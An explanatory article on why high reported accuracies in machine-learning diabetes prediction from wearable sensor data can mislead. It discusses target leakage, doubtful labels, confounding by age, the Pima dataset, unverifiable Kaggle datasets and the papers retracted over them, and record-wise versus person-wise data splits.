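# Why reported accuracy misleads in machine-learning diabetes prediction from sensor data

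## How a diabetes prediction model is built from sensor data and scored

Diabetes mellitus is a chronic condition in which blood glucose stays too high because the body makes too little insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into cells, or responds to it poorly. Miyakoshi and Ito (2024), in *Association of Blood Glucose Data With Physiological and Nutritional Data*, cite an estimate that 10.5% of people aged 20 to 79 had it in 2021. Doctors diagnose diabetes from blood, but for some years engineers have also tried to recognise it from signals collected by a smartwatch, a chest belt or a small sensor under the skin. They train machine-learning models, which are programs that find statistical patterns in labelled examples, and many studies report accuracies above 95%. Such a figure alone does not show how well a model would work on new people. That depends on who took part,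 what the model received as input, how the researchers divided the data for testing, and what they counted as a correct answer.

### Diabetes and its diagnosis

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. It usually appears in children and young adults, though it can start at any age. Type 2, which makes up more than 90% of cases according to *AI and Wearables for Type 2 Diabetes Management*, develops when the body responds weakly to insulin and the pancreas gradually fails to compensate. Gestational diabetes arises in pregnancy. Type 1 tends to cause noticeable thirst and weight loss within weeks, while type 2 can go unnoticed for years, so a device that screens the public would be useful mainly for type 2.

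Doctors use three blood tests to diagnose diabetes. The HbA1c test measures the share of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached, which reflects average blood glucose over about three months. A fasting glucose test measures blood glucose once, after a night without food. An oral glucose tolerance test measures it before the patient drinks a fixed dose of glucose and again two hours later. Results between the normal and diabetic ranges indicate prediabetes.

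| Test | Prediabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 5.7–6.4% | 6.5% or more |
| Fasting glucose | from 6.1 (WHO) or 5.6 (American Diabetes Association) to 6.9 mmol/L | 7.0 mmol/L or more |
| Glucose two hours after the drink | 7.8–11.0 mmol/L | 11.1 mmol/L or more |

One mmol/L of glucose is about 18 mg/dL, the unit used in American studies. A patient without symptoms normally needs two abnormal results before a doctor diagnoses diabetes. The cut-offs are conventions imposed on a continuous quantity, and the two bodies disagree on some of them. Someone with a fasting glucose of 5.8 mmol/L has prediabetes by one body's criteria and is normal by the other's.

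### What each sensor could reveal

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) comes closest to the blood tests. It sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells every 5 to 15 minutes for 10 to 14 days (Prioleau, Lu and Cui, *Glucose-ML*, 2025). These readings show how glucose rises and falls, which a single blood sample cannot do. *AI and Wearable Tech can Predict Diabetes Risk Before Symptoms* (EMJ) reports that in a Scripps Research study, people with type 2 diabetes often needed 100 minutes or more to return to normal after a glucose spike, while healthy participants recovered much faster.

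The other common sensors do not measure glucose. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. *Edge-AI Enabled Wearable Device for Non-Invasive Type 1 Diabetes Detection* (Gragnaniello, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists the changes that accompany type 1 diabetes, including a flatter and more lopsided T wave (the bump in the trace as the heart's main chambers recover after a beat), a longer QT interval and altered variation in heart rate. Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse optically, from the light that blood absorbs as its volume rises and falls with each beat. Diabetes can stiffen the arteries and damage the nerves that regulate the heart, and either effect could alter the pulse. *Diabetes Detection and Management through Photoplethysmographic and Electrocardiographic Signals Analysis* (Zanelli, Ammi and colleagues, 2022)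 reviews attempts to use both signals. Age and high blood pressure also alter the heart and arteries, which complicates detecting diabetes from either signal.

An accelerometer measures movement, so it can show exercise and inactivity. *Prediabetes detection in unconstrained conditions using wearable sensors* (2024) points out that it can also show patterns of eating. A breathing sensor in a chest belt measures how far the chest expands. Of all these signals, chest expansion has the least obvious connection with diabetes. The device in *DiabeticSense* (2023) instead responds to volatile compounds in exhaled air, whose concentrations differ in people with diabetes.

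Miyakoshi and Ito examined how closely wristband signals follow glucose from moment to moment in 16 people with high-normal glucose or prediabetes, who wore a CGM and a wristband for 8 to 10 days. The correlations they highlight range from 0.12 to 0.24 in absolute value. The strongest, with fluctuations in the skin's electrical conductance, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in glucose. This suggests that expectations for estimating glucose from a wristband should be modest. The study does not settle whether a wristband can distinguish people with diabetes from people without it, because no participant had diabetes.

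### Four tasks under one word

Authors use "prediction" for at least four different jobs, and success at one of them is weak evidence of success at another.

Many studies try to recognise diabetes in people already diagnosed with it. *Machine Learning-Based Diabetes Detection Using Photoplethysmography Signal Features* (2023), for example, used pulse signals from 32 people with diabetes and 54 without. The comparison group excluded anyone with hypertension or cerebrovascular disease, and its mean age was 45, against 59 for the people with diabetes. Separating these groups can show that their signals differ, but the difference may come from age or the excluded conditions rather than diabetes.

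Detecting undiagnosed diabetes or prediabetes is harder to study because every participant needs a blood test, even those who feel well. *IGRNet* used five-second ECGs from three Beijing hospitals, mostly from middle-aged and older people at raised risk, and based its labels on glucose measurements made shortly before each ECG. It used 2,251 cases for training and 663 for a separate test.

To forecast the onset of diabetes, researchers would need to record people who do not have it, then follow them for some years to see who develops it. News coverage can confuse this with detecting existing diabetes. HospiMedica's *AI Model Detects Hidden Diabetes Risk by Reading Glucose Spikes* presents the Scripps model as a way to flag people at heightened risk of developing the disease, but the researchers trained it to distinguish people who already had type 2 diabetes from healthy people. A high score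 from such a model means that someone's data resemble those of a person with type 2 diabetes. Researchers would need a follow-up study to learn whether people with high scores later develop the disease.

Estimating current glucose is a different problem because the answer is a number, not a category. *Development of Non-Invasive Continuous Glucose Prediction Models Using Multi-Modal Wearable Sensors* attempts this with wristband signals from the same 16 people as Miyakoshi and Ito. Prioleau and colleagues tried a related task, forecasting glucose 30 minutes ahead from recent CGM readings, on ten public datasets. Both tasks are naturally scored by the size of the error in mg/dL or mmol/L. A percentage "accuracy" means little unless the paper defines how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

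### From recording to score

Every study that builds a classifier goes through much the same stages, from measuring people's bodies to reporting a percentage score. Gragnaniello and colleagues, who built a small ECG device to detect type 1 diabetes, describe their stages in useful detail.

Their recordings came from D1NAMO, a public dataset. *The open D1NAMO dataset* (Dubosson, Ranvier and colleagues, 2018) describes how 20 nominally healthy people and 9 patients with type 1 diabetes wore a chest belt during their waking hours for about four days. The belt recorded ECG, breathing and acceleration, some 1,550 hours of each, or 53 hours per person. Besides diabetes, the two groups differ in age range and in how their glucose was measured. The healthy volunteers were 16 men and 4 women aged 26 to 45, all working in academic research, while the patients' known ages run from the twenties to the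 seventies. The volunteers were to prick a finger six times a day, which yielded 470 glucose readings, while the patients wore a CGM that took a reading every five minutes and yielded 8,414. One of the men in the healthy group has type 1 diabetes, but Dubosson and colleagues put him there because he had not worn a CGM.

Researchers cut a recording into windows because a classifier does not take in 53 hours of signal as a single example. Gragnaniello and colleagues used one-minute segments of ECG, filtered out electrical interference and discarded segments whose statistics suggested noise. They then took a random selection of the healthy segments to balance the classes. This left 2,497 segments from people with diabetes and 2,498 from healthy people, a total of 83 hours and 15 minutes of signal. Each segment is a record, or one row of data for the model, and the nearly 5,000 records come from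 at most 29 people.

Next, the researchers turn each window into features, which are numbers that describe it. These can be as simple as the average of a signal or the interval between heartbeats. *LLM-Powered Personalized Glycemic Assessment in Type 2 Diabetes with Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) uses five-minute averages of heart rate and breathing rate, to match the glucose monitor's interval. Gragnaniello and colleagues instead divided their ECG into five-second pieces and computed a spectrogram of each, a map of which frequencies occur at which moment. This gave them 7,740 numbers per piece.

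Each record also needs a label, and studies of this kind use the person's diagnosis. Every minute of data from a patient with type 1 diabetes is therefore labeled diabetic, including minutes when glucose was normal.

The researchers then set part of the data aside for testing. They can split it by record, assigning windows at random so that the same person may appear in both the training and test sets, or by person, so that all of one person's data goes into the same set. Gragnaniello and colleagues split by person, aiming for roughly 80% training and 20% test. They worried that with so few patients the network would learn to identify individuals from their ECGs instead of learning the signs of diabetes, which can push a score far above what the network would achieve on new people. *LLM-Powered Personalized Glycemic Assessment* also splits by person, dividing its 895 participants into training,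 validation and test sets. The validation set is for decisions made during development, such as which settings work best, so that the test set stays untouched until the end. Where data are scarce, researchers often prefer cross-validation, which repeats the split until each part of the data has served once as the test set.

In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit the labels of the training records. The score is the percentage of test records for which the finished model's output matches the label. For the ECG device, it was 89.52%.

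### Reading the score from a table of counts

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 people, of whom 100 have diabetes, close to the worldwide share. The table below, called a confusion matrix, uses invented counts.

| | Has diabetes | Does not have diabetes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Cleared by the model | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, here (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of people with diabetes whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without diabetes whom it clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who have diabetes, here 80 of 170, or 47%, and it would be lower in a population where diabetes is rarer. A rule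 that ignored the sensor data and cleared everyone would be 90% accurate, slightly better than the model, but would detect nobody with diabetes.

Accuracy combines errors on healthy people with errors on people with diabetes, so it can hide poor performance on one group. *Non-invasive Hyperglycemia Detection via Electrocardiogram Using Discrete Wavelet Transform and Machine Learning* reports that its ECG classifier was right for 97% of healthy people but only 57% of people with diabetes. A single accuracy figure would not have shown this gap. The paper compares its results with figures of 86% to 96% from earlier studies and attributes the shortfall mainly to its database, in which some people with diabetes were labelled "normal". That may well be part of the reason.

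Recall averaged over both classes, weighted by class size, always equals accuracy. Gragnaniello and colleagues report this kind of average, 0.90, beside their accuracy of 89.52%, so it adds no information about what share of diabetes cases the device would catch.

Most models produce a score and flag anyone whose score is above a chosen cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with diabetes scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The invented table contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one person with diabetes and one without. Using only the flags, the person with diabetes ranks higher in 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs, and 23,400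 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85. The underlying scores would break the ties and give a somewhat different value.

A model can rank people well and still get their risks wrong. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If the model had given each of the 170 flagged people a 70% risk, about 119 of them should have diabetes. Only 80 do, so the model would be overstating their risk by about half.

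These formulas also work when the table counts records instead of people. A thousand windows from ten people fill the same four cells as one window from each of a thousand people, so readers can't tell from the percentages how many people were tested.

### An accuracy of 98.2%

In *Machine-Learning-Based Diabetes Prediction Using Multisensor Data*, Site, Nurmi and Lohan (2023) tested whether several sensors together classify people with diabetes better than one does. They computed features from the values of glucose, ECG, accelerometer and breathing signals and from the intervals between events, looked for the best window length, and compared combinations of sensors. The algorithm was XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Glucose, ECG and accelerometer data together did best, with an accuracy of 98.2%. Adding breathing data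 left the accuracy unchanged and made training converge more slowly.

Combining sensors improved performance by nearly 4 to 5% over single sensors. If those are percentage points, single sensors already reached about 93 or 94% on their own. That would be unsurprising for the glucose sensor at least, since diabetes is defined by high blood glucose.

The abstract of the 2023 paper gives the 98.2% figure but omits the number of people, the type of diabetes, the final window length, the class balance, how the data were split and the name of the dataset. Site's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Analysis of Sensor Data Using Machine Learning Algorithms for Health Applications*, summarizes the same experiment, but its abstract also omits these details. The four sensors match those in D1NAMO, and Dubosson and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no other public dataset offered ECG and glucose series from wearable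 devices in everyday life. D1NAMO is therefore a likely source, though the matching sensors do not confirm it.

If D1NAMO were the source, the people with diabetes would be nine patients with type 1 (ten, if Site and colleagues moved the man in the healthy group), and the model would have learned to tell them from about twenty academics, most of them in their thirties. Glucose would have been measured by a few finger-pricks a day in one group and every five minutes in the other. Gragnaniello and colleagues reported 89.52% using only D1NAMO's ECG, with no person in both the training and test sets, but that result isn't directly comparable with the 98.2% because the sensors and algorithms differ, and perhaps the data and the split do too. The 98.2% is hard to interpret without knowing what data it was measured on, which people it applies to, and what it should be compared with.

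## What the labels and inputs contain, and where the data come from

A model can score 98% without learning anything useful about diabetes if one of its inputs reveals the diagnosis. This is target leakage, in which an input either measures the condition the model should predict or results from a diagnosis a doctor has already made. It is one kind of leakage, which is any information that a model receives during a study but would not have in real use. Preparing the data before splitting them into training and test sets is a separate mistake that can also cause leakage.

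One way to check an input is to ask whether it would exist, with values like those in the study, for someone whose diagnosis is not yet known. A prescription for metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, fails this check. It identifies people with diabetes very well in a hospital database, but the people whom a screening programme hopes to find have no such prescription. *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults With Diabetes*, a systematic review, found that some studies had made this kind of error by letting information about the outcome into the inputs, which inflated the models' performance.

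### Glucose and HbA1c as inputs

If a study labels people diabetic when their HbA1c is 6.5% or more, and also gives the model their HbA1c, a rule that applies the same threshold scores 100%. A neural network that scores 98% on the same data has done slightly worse than that rule. The 98% correctly measures how often the network's outputs match the labels, but it is no evidence that the network can predict diabetes, because the network only repeats the result of a blood test each person has already had.

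Real studies are usually more complicated. Doctors may have based the diagnosis on several tests and a medical history, and the model may receive one of those tests among dozens of other inputs. *Multidimensional feature fusion in longitudinal physical examination data*, for instance, classifies type 2 diabetes using check-up records of 16,653 people from a Beijing hospital. The records contain fasting glucose and HbA1c, as well as cholesterol, blood counts and waist size. With data like these, what the reported accuracy means depends on how the researchers set the label and whether they withheld the two glucose tests from the model.

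*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) gives an idea of how much HbA1c and blood glucose tests can matter, though it also uses tables instead of sensor signals. Kishore and Navaneethan merged 100,000 clinical records that include both tests with 253,680 records from a telephone survey about lifestyle that include neither, and filled each missing column with a median. A model trained only on the clinical records reached an AUC of 0.978, while one trained on the merged data reached 0.848.

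Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the difference of 0.130 to filling in the missing values. It is at least as plausible that 0.978 is high because HbA1c and glucose define diabetes, and that 0.848 is closer to what the other inputs can achieve without them. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the two models used data from different people. The meaning of "diabetic" probably changed as well, since a telephone survey has no blood tests to base a label on. Training on the clinical records twice, once with HbA1c and glucose and once without, would have isolated their effect.

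A classifier that uses a CGM is a milder case. The sensor doesn't perform any of the three diagnostic tests, but its average reading over two weeks follows HbA1c fairly closely. A common conversion puts average glucose in mg/dL at 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7, so the diagnostic threshold of 6.5% corresponds to an average of about 140. Anyone proposing a machine-learning model to recognise untreated diabetes from CGM readings should therefore show that it beats the rule "average above 140". Such a study measures how well two ways of measuring glucose agree. That could be worth knowing if the sensor were more convenient than a blood test, but recognising diabetes from glucose readings is easier than recognising it from a pulse or a heartbeat.

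Glucose is a legitimate input for other tasks. Prioleau and colleagues, whose ten datasets hold more than 300,000 days of CGM data, forecast glucose from its recent past. Anyone who wears a CGM has those readings when the forecast is made. Glucose is also a legitimate input for predicting who will develop diabetes over the coming years, provided that everyone in the study was below the diagnostic threshold at the start. A level that is raised but not yet diabetic is then an early sign of risk.

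Symptoms are harder to classify. *A Hybrid Ensemble Approach for Early‐Stage Diabetes Detection* uses a public table of 520 patients, again without sensor data, in which most inputs are complaints such as frequent urination, thirst, weight loss, blurred vision and slow healing. Diabetes causes these complaints by raising glucose, but a doctor can ask about them before ordering any test, so a model built on them might help to decide which patients need a blood test soonest. It would do little for people with type 2 diabetes who feel well, who most need early detection.

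### Who counts as diabetic

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. Cabitza (2026) ranks doubtful labels as perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning, because the usual methods assume that correct and objective labels exist.

*Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a review from September 2026, assesses eight studies in detail and raises high concerns about the quality of six. Two of the eight relied on people's own reports of whether they had diabetes. One of these two produced the highest AUCs in the review, 0.96 on its own data and 0.90 on outside data. The review concludes that these figures measure how well the model separates groups defined by self-report, rather than how well it detects confirmed disease early.

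People who have diabetes without knowing it answer "no" when asked, so they are labeled as healthy in self-reported data. The study therefore counts a model as wrong when it correctly flags one of them and as right when it misses one, even though these are the people screening is meant to find. In the same review, four of the eight studies used inputs and diagnoses from the same moment, although all four were presented as risk prediction.

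### Treatment and long-standing disease

Doctors treat diabetes once they have diagnosed it, and treatment changes the signals that sensors record. Injected insulin can push glucose well below the normal range, which rarely happens to people without diabetes. Low glucose then lengthens the QT interval on an ECG. GLP-1 receptor agonists such as semaglutide raise the resting heart rate by a few beats a minute. Many people with diabetes also take beta blockers for their heart or blood pressure, and these slow the pulse.

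A model trained on treated patients may learn any of these effects. Its accuracy would then hold for other treated patients, who already know they have diabetes, but not for undiagnosed people, whose signals are unaffected by treatment. Good treatment can also cause the opposite bias, because it brings glucose close to normal and makes a patient look healthier than an untreated one. Without a list of each participant's medication, nobody can tell which effect is larger. The cleanest test would use newly diagnosed people who have not yet started medication.

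Accuracy can also mislead when a study compares people who have had type 1 diabetes for years with healthy volunteers. Nerve and artery damage builds up over years, so the signals of long-standing patients may differ from those of healthy people far more than the signals of someone whose disease began last year. A test looks better when a study compares clear cases with clearly healthy people and leaves out everyone in between, an effect epidemiologists call spectrum bias. An accuracy of 90% can be correct for that comparison but is little guide to how well the test would work on a 55-year-old with an HbA1c of 6.6% and no symptoms, who is a much more typical candidate for screening.

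Differences in how researchers measure the two groups can also reveal the label. In D1NAMO, the patients wore a CGM and the volunteers pricked their fingers, so the time between glucose readings is enough to separate the groups. If the 98.2% that Site and colleagues reported comes from D1NAMO, and if their interval features included the time between glucose readings, the model could have scored very highly without using any glucose values. Such a score would be entirely misleading, because it would fall sharply once everyone wore the same sensor.

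### An older or heavier diabetic group

A confounder is a factor linked to both the input and the label, which can create an association between them. The most common confounder in this field is age. As people get older, type 2 diabetes becomes more common and arteries stiffen, which changes the shape of the pulse wave. A model given pulse signals can therefore appear to detect diabetes when it is detecting older age.

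In the 2023 study of pulse signals from 86 people, the group with diabetes was on average 14 years older than the other. If we assume, for illustration, that ages in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 years, the AUC from age alone is Φ(14 / (12 × √2)), or about 0.80, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. A watch that could detect only its wearer's age from the pulse would therefore appear to detect diabetes with that AUC.

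Weight causes the same problem, because heavier people tend to have a faster resting pulse and move less, and they are more likely to have type 2 diabetes.

Whether any of this is an error depends on the claim. Age and weight help predict type 2 diabetes, so a screening tool may use them, but asking people their date of birth and weighing them costs less than using a sensor. FINDRISC, a Finnish questionnaire, asks about eight things, including age, body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height), waist size and physical activity. Kishore and Navaneethan cite AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78 for it in European studies. A sensor model that reaches 0.80 when the diabetic group is older may add almost nothing to what the questionnaire provides. If the claim is that diabetes itself detectably changes the pulse, a 14-year age difference between the groups leaves it unproven.

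Researchers can recruit groups of similar age and weight. They can also train one model on age, sex and weight and a second on those plus the sensor signal, then report the difference in performance. Or they can calculate the AUC within narrow age bands, though with 86 participants each band would soon contain too few people to be informative.

### The Pima dataset

The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset, the best known in diabetes prediction, contains no sensor signals. It is a table of 768 women of Pima heritage, all aged 21 or over, from an Arizona community with one of the highest recorded rates of type 2 diabetes in the world. It came from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. *i2b2-ML* lists its eight inputs: number of pregnancies, glucose two hours into a glucose tolerance test, diastolic blood pressure, the thickness of a skin fold on the upper arm, insulin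 at two hours, BMI, a score for diabetes among relatives, and age. The outcome is positive for 268 women, or 35%, so always predicting "no" is right for 65%. According to Kishore and Navaneethan, the 1988 study that introduced the data to machine learning reached 76%.

The original task was to forecast diabetes, so two-hour glucose was a legitimate input and not target leakage, even though it is one of the diagnostic tests. The women did not have diabetes at the examination that supplied the eight measurements, which is why no two-hour glucose value in the table reaches the diagnostic threshold of 200 mg/dL. The outcome was whether they developed diabetes within about five years. Many later users have overlooked this. *Diabetes Dataset*, a repost of the table on DataHub, gives the objective as predicting whether a patient has diabetes. A paper that adopts this description will present a five-year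 forecast as detection of existing disease.

The table also records missing values as zeros in five columns. Insulin is missing for 374 women, skin-fold thickness for 227, blood pressure for 35, BMI for 11 and glucose for five. An algorithm that receives these zeros treats them as extremely low readings, and they lower the average insulin level from about 156 to 80 in the table's units. Removing every woman with such a zero leaves only 392. Two papers that both report an accuracy "on Pima" may therefore have tested their models on quite different groups of women.

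Pima can serve as a small, familiar dataset for testing software or comparing algorithms, and *i2b2-ML* uses it to test a machine-learning module for hospital databases. It cannot represent men, type 1 diabetes, or populations in which diabetes is rarer, and it contains no data from wearable sensors. *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors* warns that Pima should be treated only as a benchmark with few features, not as external validation of a model for diabetes in pregnancy.

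The share of diabetes prediction studies that use Pima is less certain than some papers suggest. Kishore and Navaneethan state that 71% of those published from 2018 to 2023 trained their models on it. They cite an earlier review for this figure, which they describe as covering more than 4,200 studies, but they don't give the number behind the percentage or explain how studies that used Pima alongside other data were counted. Their paper is also inconsistent about one of its own results, giving the highest correlation between three methods of explaining the model as 0.24 in the abstract and 0.11 in the introduction. The 71% is therefore too poorly documented to repeat as an established count. *i2b2-ML* calls the dataset "widely used", which is a safer description.

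### Two datasets without a known origin

Despite its faults, Pima has a known source, which some popular datasets lack. Kaggle, a website owned by Google, runs data-analysis competitions and lets anyone upload data. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), searched it for data to use in clinical prediction models and found tables with no indication of where they came from.

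Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two of these tables, the Stroke Prediction Dataset and the Diabetes Prediction Dataset. Both contain ordinary patient characteristics and no sensor signals. The team checked them against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for clinical prediction models. These items cover provenance, meaning where the data came from and how they were collected. Code & Cure's podcast episode about the study, *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, mentions the source, the date and setting of collection, quality checks, the outcome and the handling of missing values. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to a QUT statement (2026). D1NAMO would do far better, because Dubosson and colleagues described who took part, what they wore and for how long.

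The contents also look odd. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, but does not separate these findings by dataset. Real clinical records nearly always have gaps, so a large table with almost none suggests that someone invented the rows, filled the gaps or dropped patients with incomplete records, and no documentation exists to show which.

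Duplicates are weaker evidence, since two real people can share the same values in a table with few columns and rounded numbers. They also occur in other datasets. *Multiclass Diabetes Dataset* reports finding and removing 174 duplicates among the 1,000 subjects of an earlier public table. Checking for duplicates takes minutes, so researchers have little excuse for skipping it.

The hosts of Code & Cure report that HbA1c and blood glucose were not strongly associated in the data. This finding must concern the diabetes dataset, because only that table has an HbA1c column. The two measures should clearly rise together in a table that includes many people with diabetes as well as healthy people. A weak association would be unsurprising among healthy people alone, because a single glucose reading can differ considerably from the three-month average that HbA1c reflects, particularly after a meal.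 The dataset has 100,000 rows, the same number as Kishore and Navaneethan's clinical records. They may have used the same file, and readers should rule this out before relying on the AUC of 0.978.

Retraction Watch found that several papers named conflicting sources for the stroke dataset: clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, and electronic records from the consultancy McKinsey.

All this led the team to suspect fabrication, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup April 17 2026* (2026). The published paper concludes only that the team could not verify the authenticity of either dataset. Even if every row described a real patient, nobody would know which country, decade or kind of clinic the patients came from, so nobody could say to whom an accuracy figure applies.

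### How far the models spread

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that had built prediction models on these datasets, up from 124 in their February 2026 preprint. They found evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. One model appeared in a medical device patent, and 86 review articles cited the models. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, described the reviews to Retraction Watch as a kind of laundering, because few people who read a review look at the original data.

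The evidence of clinical use seems to come largely from the papers' own statements. Retraction Watch describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed a successful stroke diagnosis, and a third whose authors said they were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. The patent belongs to the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California. None of these accounts links the patent or a clinical use specifically to the diabetes dataset. The Medical Republic adds that 11 other models became computer or phone tools, and that two of these, both stroke calculators, were still online. It also reports that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations.

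Journals had retracted seven articles by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. Four of the notices, each titled *Retraction Note* (2026) and published in *Scientific Reports*, name the datasets. The papers by El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues, by Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, and by Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi used only the stroke dataset. The paper by Karpagam, Sarumathi and colleagues used both the stroke and diabetes datasets. The editors retracted the papers because nobody could confirm where the data came from or whether they were valid, but they did not accuse anyone of inventing data. Of the 19 authors, two agreed with the retraction, eleven disagreed and six did not reply.

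### How Kaggle and the authors replied

The fullest public defence concerns the stroke dataset. Naeem Ramzan, the corresponding author of the paper by Hassan and colleagues, answered the criticism on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. He cited 25 other articles that had used the same data and called the dataset "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation" in the field. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes a July 2026 preprint whose authors justified choosing the dataset by its use in more than 100 research articles. They took that number from the study that had exposed the problem.

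The datasets' popularity is a weak defence, because 125 papers can all repeat the same mistake. In a stronger defence, a Kaggle spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on users to describe where data come from and that synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" there. The spokesperson said such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not primary evidence for medical research or decisions, and that the two datasets do not break the site's terms of service. When Gibson complained to Kaggle, a representative told him that it was working to make synthetic data easier to recognise and that it was unclear what response he wanted.

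A researcher who only wants to know whether one algorithm runs faster than another, or handles uneven classes better, can use invented data without misleading anyone. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, which is about other diseases, openly states that its 1,000 records may be real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic, and treats them as a benchmark for methods. This defence no longer applies once a paper recommends its model for patients, as four in five of the diabetes articles did.

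The critics disagree somewhat about the remedy. Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require provenance reporting, and they recommend that Kaggle remove both datasets. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician at KU Leuven who helped develop the reporting guidelines, told Retraction Watch that repositories cannot really control how people use data and should improve their documentation. In July 2026, Kaggle deleted a different stroke dataset, a collection of face photographs that included film stars. Barnett had complained about its scientific quality for months without success, and Kaggle acted after a dental journal objected that some of the pictures infringed its copyright. Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the first two were typical.

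## Splitting by record or by person

A model can score close to 100% and still be useless for anyone outside the study, even if the data is correctly labelled and no input gives away the diagnosis. This can happen when the same people supply both the training and the test records. The model can then identify the person from the record and return the label it learned for that person in training, without detecting the disease. This is called identity confounding. Papers usually call splitting the data by record "record-wise" and splitting it by person "subject-wise".

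### How a model looks up a label

Suppose 20 people each wear a pulse sensor for an hour. The researchers cut each recording into 360 ten-second windows and label every window with the wearer's diagnosis, for a total of 7,200 records. They randomly assign 80% of the records to the training set and the rest to the test set, so each person has about 288 windows in training and 72 in testing.

People's pulse signals differ in ways that last the whole hour and often for years. Resting heart rate, arterial stiffness, finger thickness and the tightness of the clip all affect the signal. In training, the model receives 288 windows from one person, all labelled diabetic and all with that person's combination of these factors. A test window from the same person has nearly the same combination, so the model gives it the same label. The label is correct even if none of the factors is related to diabetes.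 This requires no separate step to identify the person, because any classifier treats similar records alike. For someone who wasn't in the training data, the model outputs the label of whichever participants that person happens to resemble.

Recognising people from sensor data can be very easy. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers trained classifiers on movement data to identify the child instead of the diagnosis. When the training and test sets both contained records from each child, the classifiers were right every time. Clinical tables with several visits per patient can cause the same problem, because waist size changes little between visits and blood type doesn't change.

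*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect with four imaginary people, each of whom always walks at the same speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second. The other two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. The patients are slower on average, so a sensible rule would diagnose Parkinson's below about 0.5 metres per second. That rule is right about the faster healthy person and the slower patient but wrong about the other two. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance, and a split by person gives roughly that accuracy.

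Now suppose each person has ten records and the researchers split by record. To classify one record at 0.4 metres per second, the model can use nine others at exactly 0.4, all labelled healthy. It can classify the other three people's records in the same way, so accuracy is 100%, although the speeds and diagnoses have not changed. The difference between the two splits is even larger for a model that copies the label of the most similar training record. When the data are split by person, that model gets all four people wrong, because each person's nearest neighbour in speed has the opposite diagnosis.

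### Disease, person and noise in a simulation

Real data do not reveal how much of a signal comes from disease and how much from the person. Saeb and colleagues therefore simulated data in which they set each part themselves. In their model, the value of one feature in one record is

value = a·β + b·u + c·v + d·ε

Here β is 1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person, so *a* sets the size of the disease effect. The number u is drawn at random once for each person and feature and stays the same in all of that person's records, so *b* sets how much people differ for reasons unrelated to the disease. The number v is drawn again for every record, so *c* sets how much one person's records vary. The last term shifts a feature by the same amount for everyone, so it does not affect the classification.

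They fixed *a* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, gave each person 100 records of ten features, and varied *b* and *c* from 0 to 2 and the number of people from 4 to 32. The classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They used half the data for training and half for testing. To find the true error, they also tested each trained model on ten more simulated people.

When *b* and *c* were both small, the disease effect dominated and errors were low under either split. Raising *c* made the records noisier and increased the error, especially in the split by person. Raising *b* widened the gap between the two errors. With only four people, raising *b* alone sharply increased the error by person but left the error by record low, because the training set contained each person's u. As the number of people grew, they became harder for the model to distinguish and the gap narrowed,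 though it had not closed at 32 people. The error by person followed the true error closely, while the error by record was far too low.

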